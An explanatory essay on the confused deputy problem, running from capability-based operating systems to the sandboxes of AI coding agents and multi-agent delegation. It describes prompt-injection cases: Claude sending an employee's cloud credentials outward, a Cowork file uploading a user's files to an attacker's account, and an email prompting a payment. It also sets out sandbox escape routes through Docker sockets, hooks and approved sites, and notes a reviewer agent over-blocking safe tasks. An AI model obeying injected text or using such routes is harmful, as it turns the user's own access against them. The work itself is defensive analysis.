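In their 2003 paper on capability myths, Miller and colleagues object that the table leaves out how rights change and how programs refer to files. An access list belongs to the file and refers to users or programs, so a program needs a separate way to name the file, such as a path. A program that holds a capability can also use it as the file's name, because the capability refers to the file.

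Of the seven security properties they use to compare systems, these two matter most for confused deputies:

- **No ambient authority:** a program has to select the authority it uses for each action.
- **No designation without authority:** whatever identifies an object also conveys the right to use it.

Removing ambient authority lets the compiler keep its own right to a file separate from the customer's, but a carelessly written compiler could still try every right it holds. Combining designation with authority prevents this in Hardy's case, because the customer can only designate a file by supplying the right to it. The right also arrives as part of a request, and the request shows what it is for. Combining the two also removes ambient authority, since every request has to designate something.

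Miller and colleagues conclude that capability systems make confused deputies easier to avoid, but they don't claim that these systems guarantee it, because no security model stops people from writing bad programs. They argue from the designs of the systems and did not measure how often programmers make this mistake in each kind.

### Whether capabilities can confine a program

Miller and colleagues also dispute the criticism that capability systems cannot confine a program because anyone who holds a capability can give it away. This would be a serious flaw in a sandbox, but they reply that in most capability systems, a program can send a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice needs capabilities to both. Two groups of programs with no connection between them therefore cannot create one by passing capabilities.

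Boebert made an influential version of the charge in 1984. He described a system with two levels of secrecy, in which a program at the upper level may read from the lower level but not write to it. A lower-level program has a capability to write to a memory area and stores that capability in the area itself. An upper-level program reads the area, obtains the capability and uses it to leak secrets to the lower level.

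Miller and colleagues answer that Boebert's attack works only if programs can read capabilities as ordinary data. KeyKOS and nearly all other capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the upper-level program could read the data without obtaining the capability. The attack succeeds in systems where a capability is just a string of bits and nothing controls how it is copied.

The reply addresses the charge about passing capabilities, but Bob can still benefit from a capability Alice keeps if she uses it to act on Carol at his request.

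### Confused deputies in capability systems

In *Confused deputy*, Karp (2026) asked a mailing list whether anyone had proved that capability systems cannot have confused deputies. Mark Miller replied that the 2003 argument covers only deputies that designate objects solely with capabilities. He wrote that many normal deputies do not meet this condition, although most of them are safe anyway.

William Leslie gave a counterexample in the same exchange. A deputy can put its capabilities in a lookup table and let its client choose an entry. The synchronization service would do this if it held capabilities to ten project directories and let callers pick one by name. Even if every part of the machine used capabilities, the sandboxed child could still cause writes in all ten directories.

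Rights amplification, in which a program combines two things to get access that neither gives alone, can also reintroduce the problem. For example, a sealed box can hold a capability that only someone with the matching unsealer can take out. In the earlier mailing-list discussion about testing for confused deputies, Karp used such a box to rework Hardy's story. The customer has a box containing a capability to write to the billing file. The compiler can open the box, but the customer cannot. If the customer submits the box as the destination for debugging output, the compiler may open it and overwrite the billing file.

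Karp considered it a bug for the compiler to accept a box there, because the compiler could require an ordinary capability. Miller thought rights amplification was unlikely to produce a confused deputy by accident, but acknowledged that he and his colleagues had probably not looked very hard for cases.

In *Patterns of Safe Collaboration*, Spiessens (2007) studied the question more formally, using a tool that calculates how authority can spread among interacting programs. The tool lists the ways to restrict the trusted programs' behavior that would make an arrangement safe, and Spiessens applied it to deputies that use capabilities. In this analysis, safety depends on both the deputy's behavior and the system it runs on.

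### A formal test

Rajani and colleagues also used their formal model to compare access control and capabilities. Each storage location in the model has an owner, and code may write there only if the party whose authority it runs with ranks at least as high as the owner. The system can enforce this in two ways:

- Under the access control rules, it checks the code's rights at each write.
- Under the capability rules, it checks every value the code computes, and stops the program if the value is a reference for writing to a location that the code may not write to.

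The capability rules prevent code from holding a write reference it is not allowed to use. This is how Rajani and colleagues express "no designation without authority".

They proved that the access control rules allow everything the capability rules allow, but that the reverse is false. Suppose a program may write to location A but not to location B, and it stores a reference to B in A. The access control rules allow this because the program writes only to A. The capability rules stop the program when it computes the reference to B.

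This proves that the two kinds of system differ, at least in this model. Rajani and colleagues describe their capability rules as an ideal version of what real systems do, since checking every value takes a lot of computation. Some real systems instead treat a program as entitled to use any capability it obtains.

Their definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks, given informally earlier, has a more exact form. For any attacker code c, let H(c, r) be the content of location r after the deputy's program has run with c inserted, from a fixed starting memory. The program is free of attacks if, for every c and every location r that the attacker wants to change, at least one of these conditions holds:

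1. H(c, r) = H(c′, r) for any other attacker code c′ with which the program finishes.
2. Some attacker code, running alone with only the attacker's rights, leaves the same content H(c, r) in r.

The capability rules protect Hardy's compiler under this definition. To pass the compiler a reference to the billing file, the customer's code would first have to compute one, and the system would stop the program there. But the capability rules do not protect a deputy that runs this single instruction:

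`limit := request`

Suppose `limit` holds a customer's spending limit and starts at 5. The attacker may write to `request` but not to `limit`. If the attacker writes 41 or 42 to `request`, the deputy sets `limit` to that number. Condition 1 fails because the attacker's choice affects the result. Condition 2 fails because the attacker's code, running alone, could only leave the limit at 5.

The attacker never gives the deputy a reference. The deputy has its own reference to `limit` and is allowed to use it, so no capability check fails.

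Rajani and colleagues proved that the capability rules prevent all such attacks if neither the deputy's code nor the starting memory contains a write reference to any location that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to directly. Hardy's compiler starts with a capability to the statistics file, so it would violate these restrictions unless its programmers endorsed the step that writes the statistics. Rajani and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

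### Tracking where values come from

Rajani and colleagues instead propose provenance tracking. The system labels each value according to the owners of the locations the program read to produce it. Before a write, the system compares the label with the owner of the destination. In the example, the number 42 comes from a location the attacker can write to, so the system stops the program before it changes `limit`.

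A simple version of provenance tracking follows only the values that a program copies. It would miss an attack on this deputy:

`if request then limit := 42 else limit := 41`

Both numbers come from the deputy's own code, so both have trusted labels, but the attacker decides which one the deputy uses. Full tracking also covers the data the program read to choose a branch, so it stops this program too.

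| What the deputy does | Access control | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Full tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes output to a location the attacker designates | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Copies the attacker's number into the limit | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails | Attack fails |
| Lets the attacker choose between two limits | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |

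Rajani and colleagues proved that, apart from steps that programmers have endorsed, full tracking prevents every attack under their definition, whatever the code or starting memory. But it slows programs down more than simple tracking does, and it stops some harmless ones. For example, it stops a program that has no place for an attacker's code, because a value from a less trusted location determines which of two numbers the program writes to a more trusted location.

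If a bank lets customers request a higher spending limit, its programmers would have to endorse the step that changes the limit, and then make sure their code accepts only reasonable requests.

These results conflict less with the 2003 argument than they may appear to. Miller and colleagues claimed that combining designation with authority prevents an attacker from designating an object the attacker has no right to use. In the spending-limit example, the attacker chooses a value, not an object, so the program is not a confused deputy under the narrower definition. Capabilities solve the problem Hardy described, but a service still has to check the values it accepts.

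### Software that expects names

Most existing programs and services are written to take names. Docker's daemon, for instance, accepts the path of a host directory as text. To use capabilities, its programmers would have to change the request so that callers supply an open directory. If they kept the old form for existing clients, a restricted process could continue to send paths. Hardy warned that adding capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes brought more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

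In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues nevertheless tried to add capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, without replacing its existing interfaces. A process can enter a "capability mode", which it cannot leave and which its children inherit. In this mode, the process loses access to the machine's shared sets of names, including file paths, process numbers, network addresses and the paths of Unix sockets. It can therefore use a service only if it already has a connection to it or later receives one.

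A process in capability mode can still open files inside a directory if it has a descriptor for that directory. With a descriptor for `/lib`, it can open `libc.so.7` but not `../etc/passwd`. The kernel rejects any path containing `..`, even one that would stay inside the directory. Watson and colleagues chose this rule because two cooperating sandboxes might otherwise escape by rearranging directories while the kernel was following a path.

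Watson and colleagues adapted tcpdump, a tool that records network traffic, to their capability interface with about ten lines of code, and the Chromium browser with about 100. The small changes show that the interface is convenient, but a typical program would need more work than Chromium, which its developers had already divided into several processes. Watson and colleagues call adapting a program "non-trivial" in any sandboxing system, because it requires finding out what the program depends on. Even starting another program usually involves a path, because the program's file contains the location of the software that loads it.

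### Taking access back

A capability keeps working even if its giver later wants to withdraw it, so the giver must plan for revocation. Miller and colleagues describe a method that Redell published in 1974. Alice gives Bob a capability to a forwarder, a small object that passes his messages on to Carol, instead of a direct capability to Carol. Alice keeps a control that switches the forwarder off. Once she uses it, Bob still has his capability, but it no longer works for him or anyone he shared it with.

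Alice has to set up the forwarder in advance, because she can't insert one once Bob has a direct capability to Carol. The forwarder also has to work like the object it replaces. On Unix, a process can stand in for a file by offering a pipe, a channel that carries a stream of data. But a program can't jump to the middle of a pipe as it can with a file, so this doesn't work for programs that need to do that.

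Access lists have a similar problem with files that are already open. Habitat Chronicles adds that people who cannot delegate access often share passwords instead, as when an assistant knows the boss's password. The access list is then misleading about who has access. A forwarder could record who received a capability and when they used it, though its programmers would have to build this in.

### References that grant too much

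A connection to the Docker daemon already works much like a capability. It identifies the daemon, and by default whoever holds it can use everything the daemon offers. Giving a container an open connection instead of the socket's path would therefore not make the container any safer.

File descriptors can also grant more than their holders need. Watson and colleagues point out that even a read-only descriptor permits some changes to the file's metadata, such as its permission settings. Capsicum lets a program wrap a descriptor in a capability that carries only the rights the program chooses from a set of about 60. A program can make a narrower capability from an existing one but cannot add rights. Passing on less authority than one has is called attenuation.

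Capsicum's rights restrict operations such as reading and writing, but not the content of messages sent to a service. A container allowed to send data to the Docker daemon could therefore still use the daemon to gain access to the whole host, unless a broker such as a filtering proxy blocked the request.

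## Sandboxed coding agents and the services left outside

Claude Code is a coding agent that runs on a developer's computer. It passes the developer's requests to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and carries out the tool calls Claude makes in reply. Its tools read and edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands. Claude may ask for a harmful command if it misjudges a task or follows a prompt injection, so Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox.

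Training the model to refuse malicious requests is not enough. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious request into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the request included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The request did not look like an attack because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the attack.

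### What the sandbox covers

The sandbox is off by default. When a developer turns it on, it applies to the shell commands that Claude runs and any processes those commands start. It uses bubblewrap on Linux and the built-in Seatbelt system on macOS. A sandboxed command can normally write only to the project's directory and a temporary one, and it reaches the network through a proxy that checks each destination. It can read almost every file on the computer, including credential files, unless the developer blocks them.

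The rest of Claude Code runs outside this sandbox. Anthropic explains that the built-in tools for files and web pages follow separate permission rules. If a developer uses the sandbox settings to hide a file from shell commands, Claude can still open it with the file-reading tool. Local MCP servers and hooks run with the developer's full access. Hooks are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as before a tool call.

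Claude Code's built-in tools are easier to control than MCP servers. They run inside the Claude Code process and, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, do not start arbitrary code, so a rule about paths or websites can cover most of what they do. An MCP server is a separate program that runs whatever code its author wrote.

Suppose a developer has installed an MCP server that can edit a company database. The sandbox stops shell commands from connecting to the database, but Claude can still call the MCP server's tool. A malicious program in the project could print text that Claude treats as an instruction. Claude would then call the tool, and the server would carry out the request with the developer's access, even though the program never contacted the server itself.

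Claude Code can ask the developer to approve such calls. But Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Anthropic introduced the sandbox partly in response, since Claude Code can let sandboxed commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced prompts by 84%.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a somewhat wider boundary. Its sandbox is on in the default permissions mode and, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, covers Codex's built-in file operations as well as the commands it starts. By default, commands have no network access and can write only in the workspace. Codex relies on approval for MCP servers. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that a tool call always needs approval if the tool's author has labeled the tool destructive. This rule protects the user only if the label is correct.

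Both products also let some commands run outside the sandbox. A developer can give Claude Code a list of such commands, which Anthropic describes as a convenience, not a security boundary. Claude can also ask to retry a blocked command without the sandbox. If the developer already has a rule allowing the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Codex has similar rules, and OpenAI uses them for its own engineers so that common, harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval.

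Claude Code's subagents run in the same process as the main agent and use the same sandbox settings. A subagent's shell commands are therefore still sandboxed, and MCP servers still run outside the sandbox.

### Files that outside programs act on

A sandboxed command can influence a program outside the sandbox without connecting to it, as in the earlier example of a synchronization service that follows instructions in files. Claude Code itself reads settings, hooks and MCP server lists from the project directory, where sandboxed commands can write. If a command could change those files, it could add a hook that Claude Code would later run with the developer's full access.

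The sandbox therefore blocks writes to these files, even though they are inside a writable directory. It also protects some files that other programs trust, such as shell startup files, the settings directories of two code editors, and hooks for the version control system Git. Codex similarly makes the project's Git directory and its own settings directory read-only.

These lists protect only the files that someone thought to include. Docker Compose, for example, starts containers described in a file that is usually part of the project. If a developer lets Docker Compose run outside the sandbox, Claude can edit that file and then run Docker Compose. Anthropic warns about this and recommends excluding as few commands as possible from the sandbox.

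A project's files can also be dangerous before Claude has done anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of ways to make Claude Code run a project's code before the developer had agreed to trust the project. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a hook defined there before asking the developer about trust. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before it reads or runs such material.

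In July 2026, researchers reported that trusted tools on the host had acted on files that sandboxed agents had written. Protecting more files helps, but the list of protected files needs another entry whenever a developer installs a tool that trusts another file in the project.

### Sockets and other local connections

Anthropic warns that a developer who lets sandboxed commands use a Unix socket may unintentionally give them access to a system service and a way around the sandbox. Its example is the Docker socket, which effectively gives them root access.

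Other settings open similar routes:

- **macOS services.** A developer can list system services that sandboxed commands may contact. The sandbox does not restrict what those services do for the commands.
- **Apple Events.** These are messages that let one macOS program control another. If a developer allows them, a sandboxed command can start other applications outside the sandbox.
- **Local network ports.** On macOS, one setting lets commands connect to any server on the same computer. Anthropic gives the example of a debugger that accepts requests without authentication and could then act for the command.
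- **Windows programs.** Claude Code can run in a Linux environment on Windows. That environment starts Windows programs by sending a request through a Unix socket, so opening all sockets also lets sandboxed commands start programs on the Windows host.

The defaults are meant to close all four routes. But on Linux, the sandbox component that blocks Unix sockets is optional. If it is missing, the sandbox still starts, and commands can connect to sockets. The limits on writing files do not prevent this, for the same reason that a read-only mount does not protect the Docker socket.

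### What stops working

Nx is a tool for building and testing several projects kept in one repository. It keeps a daemon running to speed up repeated work, and runs plugins and some tasks in separate processes. These processes communicate through Unix sockets, so Nx commands can fail in an agent's sandbox if the sandbox blocks those sockets. According to Nx, developers can turn off the daemon, which makes each command start more slowly, or run plugins in the main process, where their dependencies may conflict.

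On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from creating Unix sockets, so even two processes inside the sandbox can't connect to each other through one. Landlock's newer rule would permit such connections.

Signed commits fail too. Many developers have Git sign each recorded change to show who made it, and Git may ask a key agent for the signature. Inside the sandbox, Git cannot reach the key agent's socket, and this cause can be hard to recognize. Apache Magpie is an open-source framework for using AI agents in software projects. Its *Sandbox troubleshooting* catalogues such failures, including one in which the signing program reports that the private key is missing when only the connection has failed.

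Blocking this socket keeps sandboxed commands from using the developer's keys. But if the developer's company requires signed commits, the developer then has to make the commits personally, run Git outside the sandbox or open the socket.

makandra, a web development company, tells its developers to open all Unix sockets to sandboxed commands so that Claude Code can run tests that need a local PostgreSQL database. It acknowledges that this makes every socket on the system available, but considers the risk acceptable because the tests cannot otherwise run in the sandbox. Whether that is reasonable depends on the machine. If a Docker daemon runs as root and the developer belongs to the docker group, sandboxed commands can use the daemon to take control of the whole computer.

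### One socket or all of them

Nx at first recommended allowing access to every Unix socket in Claude Code. Claude Code could allow particular paths instead, but Nx built its socket names from the process ID, a counter and a time measurement, so they changed on every run and users couldn't list them in advance.

Nx later put its sockets in a fixed directory, with a second one as a fallback, and now advises developers to add both directories to the list of allowed sockets. This lets sandboxed commands use Nx without also gaining access to Docker or a key agent, and it required no change to the sandbox.

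This works on macOS, where Seatbelt can check a socket's path. Nx gives the same instructions for Linux, but Claude Code ignores the list there. It blocks sockets on Linux with a system call filter, which can examine only part of what a program asks the kernel to do:

1. The program asks the kernel to create a socket and specifies the type, such as Unix or internet. The filter can read this.
2. The program asks the kernel to connect the socket to a path. The request contains only the location in memory where the path is stored, and the filter cannot read memory.

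The filter can therefore refuse all Unix sockets at the first step, but it cannot allow one path and refuse another at the second. A Linux developer who follows Nx's newer advice still has to allow every Unix socket or turn off the features that need them. Landlock, another Linux mechanism, can control access by socket path because it decides inside the kernel, after the kernel has found the socket. A sandbox that used it could offer a list of allowed paths.

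| Agent | How a developer can allow Unix sockets |
|---|---|
| Claude Code on macOS | A list of paths, or all sockets |
| Claude Code on Linux | All sockets or none |
| Codex, according to Nx | Only by turning on general network access |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, according to Nx | A list of paths in the settings for file access |

OpenAI's account of Codex differs from Nx's. OpenAI describes a list of permitted Unix sockets. The list is part of an optional network proxy and takes effect only after the developer has turned on network access. Both accounts may be correct, because OpenAI's list covers the sockets that a command is allowed to contact, while Nx also has to create its own sockets.

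For Linux, Apache Magpie recommends that developers who open all sockets also hide the directories containing the dangerous ones, since a command cannot connect to a path missing from its view of the file system. This partial remedy again requires a list of everything to hide, whereas the macOS setting lists only what to allow.

Anthropic suggests running Docker commands outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie considers this unacceptable because it gives the agent unrestricted access to the host through the Docker daemon. Magpie instead supplies a broker that runs outside the sandbox and holds the only connection to the daemon. Sandboxed commands connect to the broker, which blocks requests such as sharing a host directory outside an approved set with a container.

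The broker also refuses requests that it cannot inspect, including those used by Docker's newer image-building system. This avoids the failure of Docker's authorization plugins, which sometimes approved requests without seeing their full contents. But it also means that some projects cannot use their normal tools through the broker. Apache Magpie tells agents to report such a refusal to the user rather than look for a way around it.

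### An approved site and an unapproved account

Network access has the same problem as sockets. Claude Code's proxy runs outside the sandbox and checks the name of each site against an allowlist of approved destinations. By default it does not decrypt the traffic, so it can identify the site a command contacts but not the action the command requests.

Anthropic learned from Cowork, its agent for general office work, how much the services outside a sandbox matter. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access a folder the user selects but almost nothing else on the host. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot work without them.

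An outside party reported that files could leave by this route. A malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude could then follow the instructions and upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy checked which site was receiving the data but not whose account it was going to.

Claude fits Hardy's definition of a confused deputy better than Anthropic's servers do. The user gave Claude access to the folder so it could do some work, the attacker's file specified what to read and where to send it, and Claude used the user's access to comply. The servers were not confused deputies, since they stored the files in the account the key belonged to.

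To fix the flaw, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts requests to its servers and forwards only those carrying the token issued to that session's virtual machine, so a request with an attacker's key fails. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. An agent that gained root there might therefore be able to interfere with the check. According to Anthropic, only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel and would still work after an agent gained root.

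Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of every function the site offers. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Anthropic approved its own site so that Cowork could use the model, but the same entry allowed file uploads to any account. In the notation used earlier, approving a site *s* adds all of D(*s*,*p*) to what the process can cause, including functions the person who approved it never considered.

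Data may leave the sandbox through any approved site where strangers can open accounts and store data. Anthropic warns Claude Code's users that approving all of github.com carries this risk, because a command could send data to somebody else's repository as easily as to the developer's. The proxy that enforces these approvals also relies on the site name that the command supplies. Some hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, so a command may be able to give an approved name and reach a different site.

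Cowork's fix would be harder to apply to other sites. The proxy would have to decrypt the requests, find the credential in each one and identify its account. Anthropic could do this for its own servers because it issues the tokens. Claude Code has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic, but the proxy uses it to insert credentials, not to check what commands send. A company that wants such checks has to supply its own proxy.

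An allowlist entry can also expose a service's flaws. OpenAI reported in 2026 that agents had reached the internet through an internal package service, which they were allowed to use to get software libraries. The service was taken over through a flaw, so it was not a confused deputy like the host tools that acted on agents' files.

### Inside or outside the virtual machine

Cowork's users are less likely than programmers to understand a shell command, so Anthropic did not want Cowork's safety to depend on their approval. In the first version, the whole agent and any local MCP servers ran inside the virtual machine. The agent included its control loop, which sends text to the model and carries out the tool calls it returns.

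In the first version of Cowork, no part of the agent could exempt a command from the sandbox's limits, which was a clear security advantage over Claude Code. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply the limits, and a prompt injection or a careless click can lead it to run a command without them.

When Cowork's control loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working entirely whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help the user find the problem. Anthropic judged the effect on security to be minimal, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to any code the agent runs.

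Anthropic moved local MCP servers from the virtual machine to the host because they were harder to audit inside the machine, and updates to it could break the software they depended on. Some servers could not work inside it at all because they had to communicate with programs on the host, such as a database. Anthropic now treats local MCP servers like any other software a user might install, and lets a company's administrators decide which ones to allow.

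This second move weakens the boundary more than the first. Moving the control loop does not change what the agent's code can reach, but a local MCP server on the host can use the user's files and network connections when the agent calls it. The virtual machine may be as strong as before, but what the agent can cause now depends on each server the user has installed. A server that only looks up entries in one database adds little, while one that runs commands lets the agent act on the host.

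Developers can still choose the stricter arrangement with Claude Code by running the entire process in a sandbox, using a tool from Anthropic, or in a container or virtual machine. The file tools, hooks and local MCP servers then share the same limits. Anthropic recommends this for unattended agents and says that the sandbox for shell commands is not sufficient on its own. This arrangement has the same drawback that Cowork's developers encountered, because a server that needs a database on the host will fail unless somebody opens a connection to it.

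None of these boundaries contains a remote MCP server, which runs on another organization's computers. A developer can read a local server's code and keep using the same version, but a remote server's operator can change what the server does at any time after the developer has approved it.

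## Subagents that call external APIs

An agent may use outside services other than remote MCP servers. Many companies offer an API (application programming interface), a defined set of requests that other programs can send them, usually over the internet. For example, a payment company's API lets a shop's software issue refunds.

Suppose a shop's support agent has a subagent read customers' messages, and the subagent's only tool searches the mailbox. A separate billing agent can issue refunds through the payment company's API. If the subagent can message the billing agent, it may be able to cause a refund without having a refund tool itself.

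The problem also occurs at the API. The billing agent's request carries a credential, a secret that identifies the shop's account. The payment company confirms that the credential is valid and issues the refund, but it can't tell from the request whether the shop's manager or a sentence in a stranger's email prompted it.

### Why copying the parent's restrictions does not help

Claude Code's subagents share the main agent's sandbox settings. If the shop's subagents did too, the mailbox subagent could do no more on the shop's machine than the support agent can. But the billing agent is not the mailbox subagent's child, so it would keep its refund tool and could still act on the subagent's messages.

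Copied restrictions do not apply to the payment company's systems either. They can stop a program from connecting to the API, but once it has connected, the credential determines which requests succeed.

Copying can also give a subagent too much authority, because a parent usually needs more than any one of its subagents. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a test system in which the main agent passed one broad credential unchanged to its subagents, and the model itself decided which actions to allow. In simulations with 8,100 possible actions, an attacker who controlled one subagent could perform all of them. The result follows from how they built the system, and both work for a company that sells security software for agents, so it is little evidence of how often real systems are this exposed.

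Some commercial systems do have a similar weakness. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review Amazon's documentation and report that on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for running agents, one agent calls another with its role's permissions rather than a narrower set based on the user's request. They attribute the weakness to components passing each other a credential but not a task. They also cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

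### Why agents accept requests from other agents

The billing agent might carry out the subagent's request even though it could refuse. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt. As a result, a model tends to treat a request from another agent as one that a person has already approved.

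Reid and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent creates a subagent with a permission that the agent itself lacks, then has the subagent use that permission. Making subagents inherit the agent's restrictions would prevent this.

Some models are much harder to deceive. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested a system in which one agent researched a task, a second reviewed it and a third carried it out on a database of email records. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each. In one attack, the first agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The reviewing agent, which used a Gemma 4 model, approved none of the unsafe tasks, even with no other safeguard in place.

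But the forged approval also made the reviewer suspicious of legitimate work, and the reviewer blocked 59% of the safe tasks. Safin and colleagues then used another call to the same model to remove claims of prior approval before the reviewer read the document. In a version of the system that also checked actions before carrying them out, this reduced the share of safe tasks blocked from 49% to 7%. The reviewer now approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the later check stopped them. Distrust between agents can prevent attacks, but it is an unreliable way to decide which requests to accept.

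### A formal condition for agents

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define a confused deputy by comparing the permissions of an agent with those of its user. Let R be the set of permitted accesses, so that (x, y) ∈ R means that x may access y. An agent that accesses a resource is a confused deputy when

(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

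Here the user is the authenticated person who started the task. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show everybody's salary. The employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If the agent runs the query, it meets both parts of the condition.

Hardy's definition requires two sources of authority, but this condition can hold for an agent that has only its own permissions. Siu and colleagues do include a second source in their explanation, where they say the agent should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own. Their formula omits the second source, which makes it similar to the broad definition in *Proof-of-Continuity*.

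It also has the same drawback. If the employee asks how many vacation days they have left, and the agent looks this up in the same database, the condition holds again, even though the company may have given the agent access so that it could answer such questions. To distinguish the two requests, someone has to record what the agent may do for each employee, and R records only who may access what.

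In another respect, the condition is narrower than Hardy's definition. It covers a user who lacks a right, but not a stranger whose email makes an agent misuse a right the user has. Siu and colleagues class the stranger's attack as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an agent following an instruction from an unauthenticated source and taking an action that does not serve the user's task. Indirect prompt injection can also fit Hardy's definition, as the flaw in Cowork did.

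Siu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework covers one agent working for one user and does not specify how permissions should pass between agents. In the shop, their formula therefore does not settle whether the manager or the subagent counts as the user. The billing agent meets the condition if the subagent is the user. It does not if the user is the manager who started the task and the manager may issue refunds, even when the request came from a subagent that should only have been reading mail.

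### An invoice summary that ends in a payment

Surapani and colleagues identify three differences between agents and the operating-system case:

- **How the deputy decides.** Hardy's compiler followed fixed code. A model's decision depends on the text it has read and can vary from one run to the next.
- **Where the authority comes from.** An agent's authority is spread across users, the company that runs the agent, subagents and outside services. Hardy's compiler got all of its authority from one operating system.
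- **How the attacker's request arrives.** Tymshare's customer entered a file name where the compiler expected one. An attacker can put a request to an agent in a document, an email or the output of a tool.

They combine these in an example with six steps:

1. A user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, which requires only permission to read.
2. The agent reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
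3. The text asks for an action, such as forwarding data or making a payment.
4. The agent passes this request to a finance subagent without the read-only limit. **The limit is lost at this step.**
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service can identify the caller, but it cannot determine that the request came from an email or that it exceeded what the user had authorized.

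The attacker's text influences the agent before the fourth step, but the finance subagent could not move money if it were still limited to reading. A developer cannot guarantee that a model will ignore every malicious email. It is easier to make ordinary software pass a limit from one agent to the next.

The limit must be in a form that software can enforce, but the user only asked for a summary. Surapani and colleagues point out that common access tokens can permit a program to read files, but can't specify which documents a task concerns, who may receive the results or when the task is finished. The agent may also leave out the limit if it describes the work to the subagent in its own words.

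In a second example, a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. At the start, the system limits the agent to reading that week's calendar. Software outside the model refuses both the salary lookup and the email. It does not have to recognize the invitation as malicious, because the limit allows neither action. Surapani and colleagues present this as an illustration of their design, not as a test of a working system.

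### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with frameworks, ready-made code that connects a model to its tools. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes two controls that a framework may apply. A capability gate determines which tools an agent can use, while per-call authorization determines whether the agent may make a particular call with the values it contains. The term "capability gate" is unrelated to the unforgeable references that Hardy proposed.

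A capability gate can give an agent a refund tool, and a format check can require the amount to be a number, but neither determines whether the customer should get the refund. If the software carries out any correctly formatted call, the model in effect authorizes its own request, possibly after reading an attacker's text.

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. None of them included by default a fixed check that would examine the values in each call before the tool ran and refuse the call if anything went wrong.

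| Software | Controls it provides by default | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Find the tool by name and usually check the format of its input | Any rule about the values, or a step in which a person approves the call |
| LlamaIndex | Checks that the named tool exists | Any rule about the values, or a step in which a person approves the call |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Limits the types of action, as does the Stripe key the developer supplies | Any rule about the amount, customer or other details of one payment |

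Stripe's restrictions can block whole categories of agent actions, but an agent allowed to issue refunds can still choose the amount. Mellafe Zuvic did not audit Stripe's remote MCP server, which may apply further checks.

Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph by running it with a scripted agent in place of a model. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found neither built-in authorization nor limits on what one agent can delegate to another. They rated MCP's authorization rules as partial protection. These rules tie each token to one server, so a thief cannot use it at another, but they do not narrow an agent's authority when it delegates a task.

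These audits describe the frameworks' defaults, and a product built with one of them may not have the same flaws, because developers can add their own checks. None of the frameworks that Dantuluri and Sundi examined is presented as an authorization system. But a developer who assumes that a framework checks each call may build an agent that accepts any payee the model outputs.

### How often models attempt unauthorized calls

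The missing check matters more if models often attempt calls that it should block. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models in which injected text presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at a mean rate of 0.189.

Rates varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, both in the cheaper group, attempted the action every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a flagship, never did, though some other flagships had high rates. The wording of the injected text also mattered. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action in about 3% of trials when the text was a crude demand, but in 46% when the text made the action seem necessary for the task.

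These figures count trials in which the model made an unauthorized call or produced a marker showing that it had followed the injected text. None of these trials was a real breach, because the tools ran in a sandbox and no real money or secrets left it. In a real system, the rate of successful attacks would also depend on how often an attacker's text reached the model and whether anything stopped the resulting call.

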